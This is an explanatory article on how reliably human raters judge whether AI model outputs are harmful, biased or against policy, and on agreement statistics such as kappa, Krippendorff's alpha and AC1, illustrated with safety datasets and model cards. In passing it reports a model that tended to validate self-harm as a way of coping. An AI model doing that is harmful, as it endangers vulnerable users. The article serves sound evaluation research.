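# How reliably people judge whether an AI model's output is harmful

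## What is being judged, by whom, and what would make the judgments reliable?

Companies and researchers who build AI language models test them for harmful output, and nearly every such test relies on people to read what a model wrote and decide whether it is acceptable. These people are called raters (papers also use annotator, coder and adjudicator). Each item they judge is usually one model response together with the conversation before it, and a rater's verdict on an item is called a label. Raters often disagree, even when they have read the same instructions. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters, working independently, give the same items the same labels.

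DICES is a public dataset of 350 conversations with a chatbot, each with safety ratings from 123 people. In one conversation, the user argues that the "Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall". The model replies kindly, dwells on the wonders of nature and then changes the subject by asking, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found that raters split over this reply. A rater could mark it safe because it contains nothing dangerous and moves the talk elsewhere, or unsafe because a warm reply with no correction leaves the user's claim standing and may look like assent.

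Some DICES raters judged deflections harmful because they saw them as tacit acceptance. The safety experts who set the dataset's gold labels, which count as correct, classed such deflections as safe. Oesterling and colleagues nonetheless thought the dissenting raters had a point, because the safety policy (the written rules on what counts as a violation) left open whether changing the subject was good enough.

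### Where the labels go

Developers train models on labelled examples and turn labels into the reward signals that shape a model's behaviour. Labels of the same kind later determine the finished model's score. A benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring method, is only as good as its labels. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark covering 13 language settings, used a language model to generate its labels and then paid people to check them.

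Researchers also use human labels to check labels that machines produce. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven openly available models. Two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs, about one in forty. The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, used as an automated judge, labelled the same 1,050. Once the researchers decided that it agreed with the people well enough, they used its labels for the whole collection. They then used the labelled collection to train safety classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful responses so that a system can block them. Most of the study's figures therefore depend on the two people's judgments of the 1,050 pairs.

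Some judgments affect whether a model is released. In red teaming, testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving, and someone must decide which attempts succeeded. Google's guidance for developers also describes assurance evaluations, which a group outside the model team runs at major milestones for governance and review. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says the model met launch thresholds for child safety that expert teams had developed. The card's safety scores come from automated tests, but where the model scored worse than its predecessor, staff read the flagged responses and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. This human judgment of harm changed how the company interpreted the scores, but the card gives no figure for how closely the staff agreed with one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers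 to the same approach.

Anthropic describes a similar mixture in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical document released with the model in 2026. Internal policy experts write a simulated user's persona and tactics, a Claude model plays that user, and the experts read the transcripts. They noticed that the new model tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping, even in replies that discouraged it. Before launch, Anthropic added wording against this to its consumer app's standing instructions.

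### Who the raters are

*BabelSafe* used ten paid crowd workers for each item, at $12 an hour. The researchers screened them for language and for a record of approved work. Other projects use a few raters and train them first. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend training with practice rounds and feedback. For *CourtGuard* (2026), a framework that checks responses against any policy the user supplies, three people labeled 850 responses using a written policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

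Policy staff who review transcripts know their company's rules far better than a crowd worker could. Domain experts, such as clinicians or child-safety specialists, matter when the judgment depends on knowledge that a lay reader lacks. For example, Anthropic's reviewers counted it as progress that a new model was less likely to suggest holding ice cubes as a substitute for self-harm, because the value of such methods is clinically contested and research has not shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. A lay rater might well mark the same suggestion as caring and safe.

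Researchers sometimes help judge the outputs in their own studies. For *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, two raters labelled 185 responses without knowing which model had written them, once for refusal and once for unsafe compliance. The paper's authors then settled five labels that remained unresolved, too few of the 370 to change a result much. The practice is riskier when authors who hope for a particular result do all the rating.

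### Harmful, biased or against the rules

Papers report judgments of whether an output is harmful and whether it breaks a policy as safety results, but these are different judgments. Raters in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) judged harm. They scored each response on a five-point scale from not at all harmful to extremely harmful, with a separate zero for refusals, so they had to form their own view of how bad the consequences might be. The *BabelSafe* raters saw the item, its risk category and the relevant rule, and decided whether the item violated that rule. A rater can decide that a response violates the rule even if they think the rule is too strict, and can also consider a response dangerous when it doesn't violate the rule.

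Another DICES conversation shows that whether a reply would cause harm is a separate question from whether it breaks a rule. A model suggested tea for a cough. Few people would expect this to harm anyone, yet some raters marked the reply unsafe, apparently because it could pass for medical advice. Google DeepMind's policy prohibits medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus, so it would presumably allow the reply, but a policy against any medical advice from a chatbot would not. The rules also change over time. In a new set of tests on influence operations, Anthropic counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful even when the response doesn't complete the request. A response that fails under that criterion could have passed under a narrower one, even though its effects would be the same.

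Bias is also hard to judge because a single response may not reveal it. A persuasive essay for one side of a political dispute is unobjectionable if the model will write an equally good one for the other side. Anthropic tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing positions, and an automated judge checks whether the model engages with both at comparable depth and quality. Raters who see one item at a time cannot make that comparison. They can spot other kinds of bias, such as a demeaning stereotype, and the DICES raters answered a question about bias as well as an overall one about safety. Bias is distinct from rule-breaking, since a response can show either one without the other.

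### The prompt, the response or the whole exchange

Raters also need to know which part of the text they are judging. Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another begins to list the steps. The prompt asks for something harmful in both cases, but only the second response is harmful.

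In Mishra and colleagues' data, labels on the prompts matched labels on the responses for only 50.46 percent of the pairs, barely better than chance. Most of the mismatch came from safe responses to prompts labeled malicious. Just over half of the 6,000 prompts had that label, but only 509 of them drew a harmful response from any of the seven models, and only 18 drew one from all seven. Part of the mismatch comes from what the prompt labels meant. The prompts came from several older datasets, and "malicious" meant a harmful instruction in one of them and a prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) in two others. The automated judge did not create the mismatch, since the labels that two human raters gave the responses in the smaller sample matched the prompt labels only 61 and 57 percent of the time.

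Raters confuse the harmfulness of the user's message with that of the model's response, even when their instructions are explicit. The DICES raters had to judge the model's response alone, so a refusal should have counted as safe whatever the user had written. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a small set of readable rules to each rater's labels and compared them with rules fitted to the gold labels. They found that some raters systematically marked a conversation unsafe when the user had behaved badly and the model had not. The labels alone would not have shown that these raters were answering a different question from everyone else. The same mistake is easy to make in many safety datasets, because they give a prompt and its response a single label.

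Longer conversations need a third unit of judgment, the conversation as a whole. Anthropic scores its multi-turn tests by the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so one bad reply can fail a conversation even if every other reply would pass on its own.

### Reliability, accuracy and validity

The theory of reliable labels comes largely from content analysis, the branch of communication research in which people sort texts into categories to produce data. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) frame the problem as whether labels reflect properties of the items that other people could also agree on, or the quirks of the people who assigned them.

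Klaus Krippendorff distinguished three kinds of reliability. Stability (also called intra-rater reliability) means that a rater gives the same item the same label again later. Reproducibility means that different raters, working independently from the same written instructions, give the same labels. Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard. Krippendorff acknowledges in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that accuracy would be the strongest evidence, but such standards are rarely available, and a standard that covered every item would make raters unnecessary. He recommends reproducibility because it reflects both a rater's own inconsistency and the differences between raters, and because researchers can nearly always test it. They usually estimate it with numerical measures of agreement.

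For the test to work, raters must not confer, and the items should be a random sample, or close to one, of the material in question. The raters should also be, in Hayes and Krippendorff's words, "common enough to be found elsewhere", so that another team could repeat the exercise. Krippendorff warns that undocumented training, raters with a stake in the outcome and settling doubts by discussion all raise agreement without making the labels more reproducible. Company policy experts may make excellent judgments, but they fit these conditions badly because an outside team cannot hire equivalent people or reconstruct what they have learned on the job.

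In safety work, gold labels serve as the trusted standard, so it matters where they came from. The gold labels in *CourtGuard* are its three raters' own labels, and the paper cites their high agreement as the reason to trust them. A system that scores well against those labels has matched three people's reading of one policy, which may or may not be correct. In *BabelSafe*, individual raters matched the dataset's labels 81.6 percent of the time, but a language model had produced those labels and the raters were there to check them, so a mismatch could mean that either the label or the rater was wrong. By design, the benchmark's responses also sit close to the policy's boundaries, where mismatches are most likely.

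Validity is a separate property. Labels are valid if they capture what the study is about, and raters can agree closely on labels that don't. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting their raters to agree, and succeeded, but the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime drama *Walker Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. The same problem could arise with the Mount Everest reply. If the policy added a line saying that deflection counts as safe, most raters would agree on the label, but their agreement wouldn't show whether leaving a false belief uncorrected harms a person.

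Disagreement between raters limits what a label can prove. The two people who read the 1,050 responses for Mishra and colleagues gave the same label to about 93 percent of them. But one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, so the rate of harmful responses was 15 percent or 10 percent, depending on the rater. Changing the rater was therefore enough to produce a drop that most readers would take for progress if a developer reported it between two versions of a model.

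The conventional view in content analysis is that agreement between raters is a precondition of validity, so nothing can be inferred from labels that other people cannot reproduce. This assumes that each item has one correct label and that any disagreement must be somebody's error. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) reject that assumption in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*. They argue that some texts support more than one reading, and that raters who disagree about such a text are recording something true about it. They call this valid disagreement and require that it be replicable. If a fresh panel split over the Mount Everest reply in much the same proportions as the first, they would count the split as a finding about the reply, while on the conventional view it would show that the policy needed another sentence or the raters more training.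 Both camps accept that raters make mistakes and that instructions can be unclear. They disagree about whether anything has gone wrong when careful people understand the same clear rule and still give different labels.

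## How is agreement between raters measured, and how much is enough?

The simplest measure of agreement between raters is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. If two people label the same 100 model responses safe or unsafe without conferring, and their labels match on 74, percent agreement is 74 percent. Very different sets of labels can produce the same figure.

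| Number of responses | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say unsafe | 37 | 7 |
| Only rater 1 says unsafe | 13 | 13 |
| Only rater 2 says unsafe | 13 | 13 |
| Both raters say safe | 37 | 67 |

In table A, each rater calls half of the responses unsafe, and both flagged 37 of the 63 responses that either flagged. In table B, each rater calls a fifth of the responses unsafe, and both flagged only 7 of the 33 that either flagged. A company deciding which responses to fix would find the labels in table A far more useful. Percent agreement is the same for both tables because it counts agreement on "safe" the same as agreement on "unsafe".

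### Taking chance into account

Raters sometimes agree by chance. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, tabulate the answers of two raters who each say yes to 90 of 100 items. Both say yes to 81 items and both say no to one, so they agree on 82 percent. Two people who said yes at random 90 percent of the time, without looking at the items, would be expected to agree just as often, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. Artstein and Poesio note in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) that people who pick evenly at random will match half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Raw agreement percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

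Most chance-corrected measures share one formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how much the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Statisticians disagree about how to estimate chance agreement.

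An early coefficient called S calculates chance agreement as if raters who guess use every label equally often, so a researcher could raise S by adding labels that nobody would use. Scott's pi, from 1955, avoids this by calculating chance agreement from the labels the raters gave. It pools both raters' labels, squares the proportion in each category and adds up the squares. In table A half of the pooled labels are "unsafe", so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and pi is (0.74 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.48. In table B a fifth are "unsafe", so chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 and pi is (0.74 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.19.

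Cohen's kappa, from 1960, estimates chance agreement from each rater's own label proportions. For each category, it multiplies rater 1's proportion by rater 2's, then adds up the products. In tables A and B, rater 1 uses each label as often as rater 2 does, so kappa equals pi.

Pi and kappa differ when one rater is stricter than the other. If rater 1 says "unsafe" in all 26 disputed cases in table A, rater 1 flags 63 responses and rater 2 flags 37. Pi stays at 0.48 because the pooled labels still split evenly. Kappa rises to 0.51 because raters who flag at such different rates would agree less often by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious fault because a consistent difference in strictness is evidence of unreliability and should not raise a reliability score.

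Artstein and Poesio defend kappa more narrowly. An optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one will seldom agree, they argue, but when both say "buy", the advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. They also recommend pi or its relatives, though, for judging whether other raters could reproduce a set of labels. The choice between pi and kappa rarely changes the result much in practice. Both are roughly 0.7 for the two people who labelled responses for Mishra and colleagues, even though one was much stricter than the other.

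Safety studies often use more than two raters. Joseph Fleiss extended the method in 1971 by counting pairs of raters. If ten people label a response, as in *BabelSafe*, and eight say it breaks the rule, 28 pairs agree that it does and one pair agrees that it doesn't. That makes 29 of the 45 pairs, so the response scores 0.64. Observed agreement is the average of these scores over all items. Chance agreement comes from the pooled labels, as in Scott's pi. Fleiss nevertheless called the result kappa, so a paper that reports "kappa" for a large panel has usually calculated a form of pi.

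### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between the labels raters gave the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha is 0 when labels for the same item differ as much, on average, as labels drawn at random.

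*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a short formula for two raters and two labels, alpha = 1 − ((N − 1) × D) / (S × U), where N is the total number of labels, D is the number of items the raters labeled differently, and S and U are the numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Table B has 200 labels, 160 "safe" and 40 "unsafe", and the raters disagreed on 26 items, so alpha is 1 − (199 × 26) / (160 × 40) = 0.19. The same formula gives 0.48 for table A.

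Alpha differs from pi here only by a correction for small samples, which matters in tiny datasets. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two raters judge ten items and agree on six, which gives an alpha of 0.095 and a pi of about 0.05.

Many researchers prefer alpha because it can be calculated when labels are missing, which is routine when a project sends different items to different people. The calculation compares every label on an item with every other label on that item, and weights the comparisons so that each label counts once however many raters the item had. It leaves out any item with only one label because there is nothing to compare that label with. Krippendorff gives an example with four raters, 12 items and five categories, in which 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing and one item has a single label. Without that label, the remaining 40 give an alpha of 0.743.

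That figure treats the categories as nominal, with no order and the same distance between any two different labels. This makes little sense for the five-point harm scale in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, where a 4 and a 5 are closer together than a 1 and a 5. Ordinal alpha weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two ranks. That distance is half the number of labels at each of the two ranks plus all the labels at the ranks between them. In Krippendorff's data, 9 labels are at rank 1, 13 at rank 2 and 10 at rank 3, so the distance from rank 1 to rank 3 is 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5. Ordinal alpha for those data is 0.815.

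Nominal and ordinal alpha can differ widely for the same ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, according to how likely each article made a political challenger's victory seem. Nominal alpha was 0.48 and ordinal alpha was 0.76, because most disagreements were only one step apart. Readers can't interpret an alpha for a severity scale unless the paper says which version it used. If the evaluation later converts the scale to pass or fail, the relevant measure is how well raters agree on that result.

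### One rater's score or the panel's average

For numerical scores, researchers often report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. It is closely related to alpha, and for two raters and evenly spaced numbers alpha equals one of the older intraclass correlations. Two versions are common in work with panels, and they answer different questions:

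ICC(2,1) = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

ICC(2,k) = item variance / (item variance + (rater variance + residual variance) / k)

The 2 in ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) refers to a design in which every rater scores every item and the raters are treated as a sample from a larger pool. Rater variance arises because some people are consistently harsher than others. Residual variance covers everything else, including one person's unusual reaction to one response. ICC(2,1) measures the reliability of a single rater's scores, while ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average of k raters' scores, since averaging partly cancels out individual differences.

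Suppose the three variances are 3, 1 and 6. ICC(2,1) is then 3/10, or 0.30, which almost anyone would call poor. If ten raters score each response, the ICC for their average, ICC(2,10), is 3/3.7, or 0.81. With 123 raters, the number who judged each DICES conversation, even a single-rater value of 0.10 would become 0.93 for the average. The single-rater and average values are both correct. A high value for the average means that another panel of the same size, drawn from the same pool, would produce similar averages. It doesn't mean that the panel's members agreed with one another, and a study that later relies on one rater per item can't use it as evidence that its ratings are reliable.

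Hayes and Krippendorff likewise accept Cronbach's alpha (a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha) as a measure of how reliable an average is, but reject it as a measure of agreement. Cronbach's alpha also ignores rater variance, so two people whose scores always differ by one point would get a perfect result without ever agreeing.

### The prevalence problem

Table B has a much lower coefficient than table A, even though the raters matched equally often, because the tables differ in prevalence, the share of items in the category of interest. When one label is very common, raters will often match by chance, so the same percent agreement gives a lower coefficient.

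By Artstein and Poesio's algebra, when two raters call the same share of responses unsafe, kappa equals the share of one rater's "unsafe" responses that the other also calls unsafe, minus the share of the first rater's "safe" responses that the other calls unsafe. This is 74 percent minus 26 percent in table A, and 35 percent minus 16 percent in table B. The lower kappa in table B means that knowing one rater flagged a response helps little in predicting whether the other did.

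In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) argues that kappa and pi are poor measures of rater reliability in such cases. Gwet's model has two raters who are equally accurate on both kinds of item and whose errors are independent. How often they agree then depends only on their accuracy, but kappa falls towards zero as one category becomes rare. Under these assumptions, the same two raters, with the same accuracy, could have produced both tables above, even though kappa is 0.48 in table A and 0.19 in table B. If each is right about 85 percent of the time, they would on average produce table A when half of the responses are harmful and table B when about 7 percent are.

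Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the general formula but estimates chance agreement differently. Two raters can agree by chance only if at least one is guessing, and Gwet estimates how often this happens from how evenly the labels are spread. With two labels, where p is the proportion of "unsafe" among all labels, the estimated probability of a guess is 4p(1 − p). A guess produces a match half the time, so chance agreement is 2p(1 − p). In table B, chance agreement is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and AC1 is (0.74 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.62. In table A, AC1 is 0.48, the same as kappa.

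AC1 also changes with prevalence, but in the opposite direction to kappa. Gwet would reply that AC1 is close to the correct value where kappa fails. Gwet's target is the share of items that both raters classify with certainty, after removing matches that occurred by chance. For the 85-percent raters, this share is 0.65 in both samples. AC1 is close to 0.65 in table B and too low in table A.

Under the same model, however, fewer than 6 of the 20 flags each rater gave in table B would be correct, compared with about 42 of 50 in table A. Artstein and Poesio hold that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, so raters who face a rare category have to show that they can agree on it. Gwet's own example seems to support them. Two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not, and they match on 94.4 percent. Pi is −0.03, which Gwet calls the opposite of what intuition suggests,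 and AC1 is 0.94. But all 118 matches are in the common category. One rater put five people in the rare category, and the other put two different people there. If the common category were "safe" and the rare one "unsafe", these raters would never have agreed that a response was unsafe.

Lombard and colleagues found no consensus on a best index, and reported a general view that measures that ignore chance agreement are too generous and measures that correct for it are too strict. Krippendorff replied in *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004) that their discussion revealed numerous misconceptions about how the measures behave. The case for alpha or kappa is stronger in safety evaluations, because harmful responses are usually rare and are what the evaluation is meant to count. AC1 is still a useful reminder that a low kappa on a mostly harmless sample doesn't prove that the raters were careless.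 The four counts in a table like those above are more informative than any coefficient, because a reader can use them to compute all the coefficients.

### Values below zero

Alpha is negative when raters' labels for the same item differ more than labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would. A large negative value points to systematic disagreement. For example, if rater 2 in table A had misread the form and swapped "safe" with "unsafe" throughout, agreement would drop to 26 percent and kappa to −0.48.

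Small negative values are harder to interpret. Krippendorff wrote in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis* (1992) that alpha can fall below zero only through "consensual disagreement", in which raters differ in a consistent way. In his 2011 guide, he added sampling error as a cause. Gwet's example shows how much a few cases can matter. Its value of −0.03 depends on seven disputed cases, and would have been positive if the raters had agreed on a single case in the rare category. A value like this means there is no evidence that the labels distinguish between the items. It can't show that the raters belong to opposing camps, that the question has no answer, or which rater is mistaken.

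The size of the panel also limits how low the coefficient can go. Two raters can reach −1 by contradicting each other every time, but ten raters with only two labels cannot all contradict one another. Their lowest possible coefficient in a large sample is about −0.11, which occurs when every item splits the panel in the same proportions. A coefficient of −0.1 is therefore close to the worst possible result for ten raters, but could easily be noise for two.

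### The conditions for a reliability test

An agreement coefficient is only as good as the labels it is calculated from, so content analysts insist on independent raters, shared written instructions and a representative sample. Krippendorff's textbook, as Artstein and Poesio summarise it, is stricter about the instructions, usually called a codebook. They should be complete and give step-by-step directions, and researchers should finish them before the test begins rather than add rules as awkward cases turn up. Krippendorff also calls for at least three raters, and enough to reflect the range of people who will have to understand the results.

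The test sample should also contain each category often enough to yield at least five chance agreements. This is demanding for safety work. In table B, the raters would agree on "unsafe" by chance in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of cases, so the sample would need 125 responses, more than the example has. If each rater flagged 5 percent of responses, it would need 2,000. Researchers can use a smaller sample if they fill it with difficult or harmful items, but then neither the prevalence nor the coefficient will match ordinary use.

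Published research often falls short of these standards. Lombard and colleagues examined 200 content analyses from 1994 to 1998 and concluded that researchers often failed to report reliability and often relied on percent agreement. They also cite a review of consumer research in which 36 percent of studies gave only one overall reliability figure. Such a figure can hide weak agreement in a single category, so a safety study could report high agreement across all of its policies even if its raters hardly agreed about self-harm.

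### How high is high enough?

Krippendorff's usual rule is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. He later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers more often use a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. The psychologist Domenic Cicchetti published another scale in 1994 for clinical assessments, and researchers apply it to both kappa and the ICC.

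| Scale | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | below 0 poor; 0 to 0.20 slight; 0.21 to 0.40 fair; 0.41 to 0.60 moderate; 0.61 to 0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Cicchetti | below 0.40 poor; 0.40 to 0.59 fair; 0.60 to 0.74 good; 0.75 and above excellent |
| Krippendorff | below 0.667 too low to rely on; 0.667 to 0.80 tentative conclusions only; 0.80 and above acceptable |

A coefficient of 0.65 is "substantial" to Landis and Koch, "good" to Cicchetti and too low for Krippendorff. By the same three standards, the 0.48 in Table A is "moderate", "fair" and unusable, respectively. The choice of statistic can matter even more than the choice of scale. On Landis and Koch's scale, the agreement in Table B is "slight" when measured by kappa and "substantial" when measured by AC1.

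None of these boundaries comes from a calculation of how much error a study can tolerate. Landis and Koch called their own divisions arbitrary. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), trace the 0.80 rule to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. Content analysts of the time looked for correlations between hand-coded variables, and Krippendorff observed that these tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.80. In the 1990s, computational linguists applied the number to kappa and used it for a different purpose, judging data for training classifiers. After reviewing a decade of that practice, Artstein and Poesio described choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art".

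Reidsma and Carletta tested the rule with simulated data in which they knew the correct labels. They corrupted the labels to imitate human error, trained a neural network on the result and scored it against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the errors were random, the network learned well even from labels with a low kappa, and it scored better against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so its score against the corrupted labels was misleadingly high. This could happen even with kappa above 0.80 if the features were only weakly related to the correct label. They advise examining what kind of disagreement the data contain as well as how much. A safety team would therefore check whether the disagreements are scattered or whether one rater keeps flagging the same sort of response.

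Any threshold also needs to allow for sampling error. By the standard large-sample formula, the 95 percent confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.31 to 0.65 in table A and from just below zero to about 0.41 in table B. With 100 responses, the two intervals overlap. For alpha, Hayes and Krippendorff estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, recalculating the coefficient thousands of times on random resamples of the data. Their newspaper ratings had an alpha of 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated about a 1 percent chance that the true value was below 0.70 and about a 95 percent chance that it was below 0.80. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) recommends a different resampling method, the jackknife, and reports that it gives much better intervals than the customary bootstrap.

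Agreement significantly better than chance is much too low a standard, because almost any two people who read the items will reach it. Hayes and Krippendorff want researchers to ask whether the labels fall too far short of perfect agreement for their intended use. For example, labels with an alpha of 0.6 might be good enough to show that one model is far more harmful than another, but useless for deciding whether a particular response should count as a violation.

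### What OpenAI's figure can tell a reader

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users in serious mental health situations, and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. The experts agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability. However, the report doesn't include the table of counts needed to calculate how much agreement to expect by chance.

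The post gives no chance-corrected coefficient and doesn't say how often the clinicians used each label. If the percentages refer to pairs of clinicians who used the labels equally often, the range of possibilities is wide:

| Share of responses each clinician calls undesirable | Kappa at 71 percent agreement | Kappa at 77 percent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 30 percent | 0.31 | 0.45 |
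| 20 percent | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The word "fair" could describe the top row, which falls within Cicchetti's "fair" band, or much of the middle row, which falls within Landis and Koch's. OpenAI doesn't say whether it was using either scale, and neither applies to raw percentages.

Even without the missing counts, a reader can calculate an upper limit on reliability. With two labels, chance agreement under Scott's pi is at least 50 percent, so 77 percent agreement between pairs of raters gives a pi of at most 0.54. Alpha would be almost identical in a sample of this size. An alpha of 0.667 requires at least 83 percent agreement between pairs, and 0.80 requires at least 90 percent. On the most natural reading of OpenAI's figure, the clinicians' labels therefore fall below Krippendorff's minimum even for tentative conclusions.

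That reading depends on how many clinicians judged each response, which the post also does not state. If three did, and OpenAI counted agreement only when all three matched, one pair out of three would still agree on every response that split them. Pairwise agreement would then be 81 to 85 percent, and the highest possible alpha would be between 0.61 and 0.69.

To interpret the figure, a reader would need to know how many clinicians rated each response, how agreement was calculated and how often each label was used, separately for mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. It would also help to have an alpha with its confidence interval, the written instructions and a statement of whether the clinicians worked independently. The selection of responses matters too, because OpenAI says it chose especially difficult conversations for its evaluations, and experts may well agree more often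 about ordinary ones.

The counts should also be reported separately for each model. Undesired answers were far less prevalent among GPT-5's responses than among GPT-4o's, so clinicians who rated both sets with equal care could have had the same percent agreement on each but quite different kappas.

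## How often do raters agree that a model output is harmful, biased or against policy?

Published figures for agreement on whether model outputs are harmful range from below 0.3 to a perfect 1.0, on scales where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers gave raters different material and instructions and used different statistics to measure agreement, so a figure means little without those details.

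### The early datasets

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attempts by crowd workers to elicit harmful output from Anthropic's chatbots. Each worker scored their own success from 0 to 4, and three reviewers later scored a random sample of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to two values, with 3 and 4 counting as success, and to 0.55 when they also dropped the attacker's score. The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They also doubted that crowd workers could always judge the result, since judging how harmful bomb-making instructions are requires some knowledge of weapons or chemistry.

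*BeaverTails* (2023) is a collection of 99,734 question-and-answer pairs. An average of 3.34 crowd workers checked each pair for 14 kinds of harm, which determined whether it was labeled safe or unsafe overall. They agreed on the overall label 81.68 percent of the time. About 55 percent of the labels were "unsafe", so if the agreement figure measures how often two workers agreed, chance agreement was about 51 percent and Scott's pi about 0.63.

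In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) relabelled part of WildGuardMix, the 2024 dataset behind the safety classifier WildGuard. They used classifiers to select prompts with a predicted 35 to 65 percent chance of being harmful. Annotators rated these prompts, without any model response, on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. On the 225 prompts that more than one person rated, kappa was 0.55 after the researchers reduced the scale to safe or harmful. The new labels matched the original ones for only 72 percent of prompts. Labels in the rest of WildGuardMix are probably more reliable, because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases.

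### Eight models, one set of prompts

The most detailed figures come from *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, and the researchers sent the same prompts to four models and later to their successors. Seventeen raters scored the first batch of responses and 12 scored the second, without knowing which model had written each response. Almost every rater scored every response in their batch, for a total of 82,256 ratings.

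| Model | Ratings marked as refusals | Ratings of mildly harmful or worse | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 19% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen Omni | 40% | 34% | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31% | 39% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2% | 62% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Pixtral Large | 1% | 55% | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 19% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
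| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 11% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | under 1% | 27% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

AC2 is the version of Gwet's AC1 for ordered scales, and it counts near misses as partial agreement. The two Claude models rank highest for rater agreement on AC2 but close to lowest on alpha. Raters gave identical ratings nearly as often for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as for GPT-4o, yet alpha was 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.94 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's responses ranged from many flat refusals to a minority that raters scored as seriously harmful. More than 90 percent of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were "not at all" or "mildly" harmful. When responses differ so little in rated harm, occasional one-step disagreements are enough to lower alpha.

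The low alphas can't establish the researchers' conclusion that some models' outputs are inherently ambiguous, because occasional rating mistakes on nearly uniform responses would also produce low alphas. They do mean that one person's rating is a poor guide to which of Claude's or GPT-5's responses are worse.

When raters disagreed, their ratings were usually one step apart, most often "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". Almost no pairs of ratings were at opposite ends of the scale. Ratings seem to have depended more on the prompt than on how strict the rater was. In the researchers' statistical model, prompts varied more than six times as much as raters did, although the model did not fully converge.

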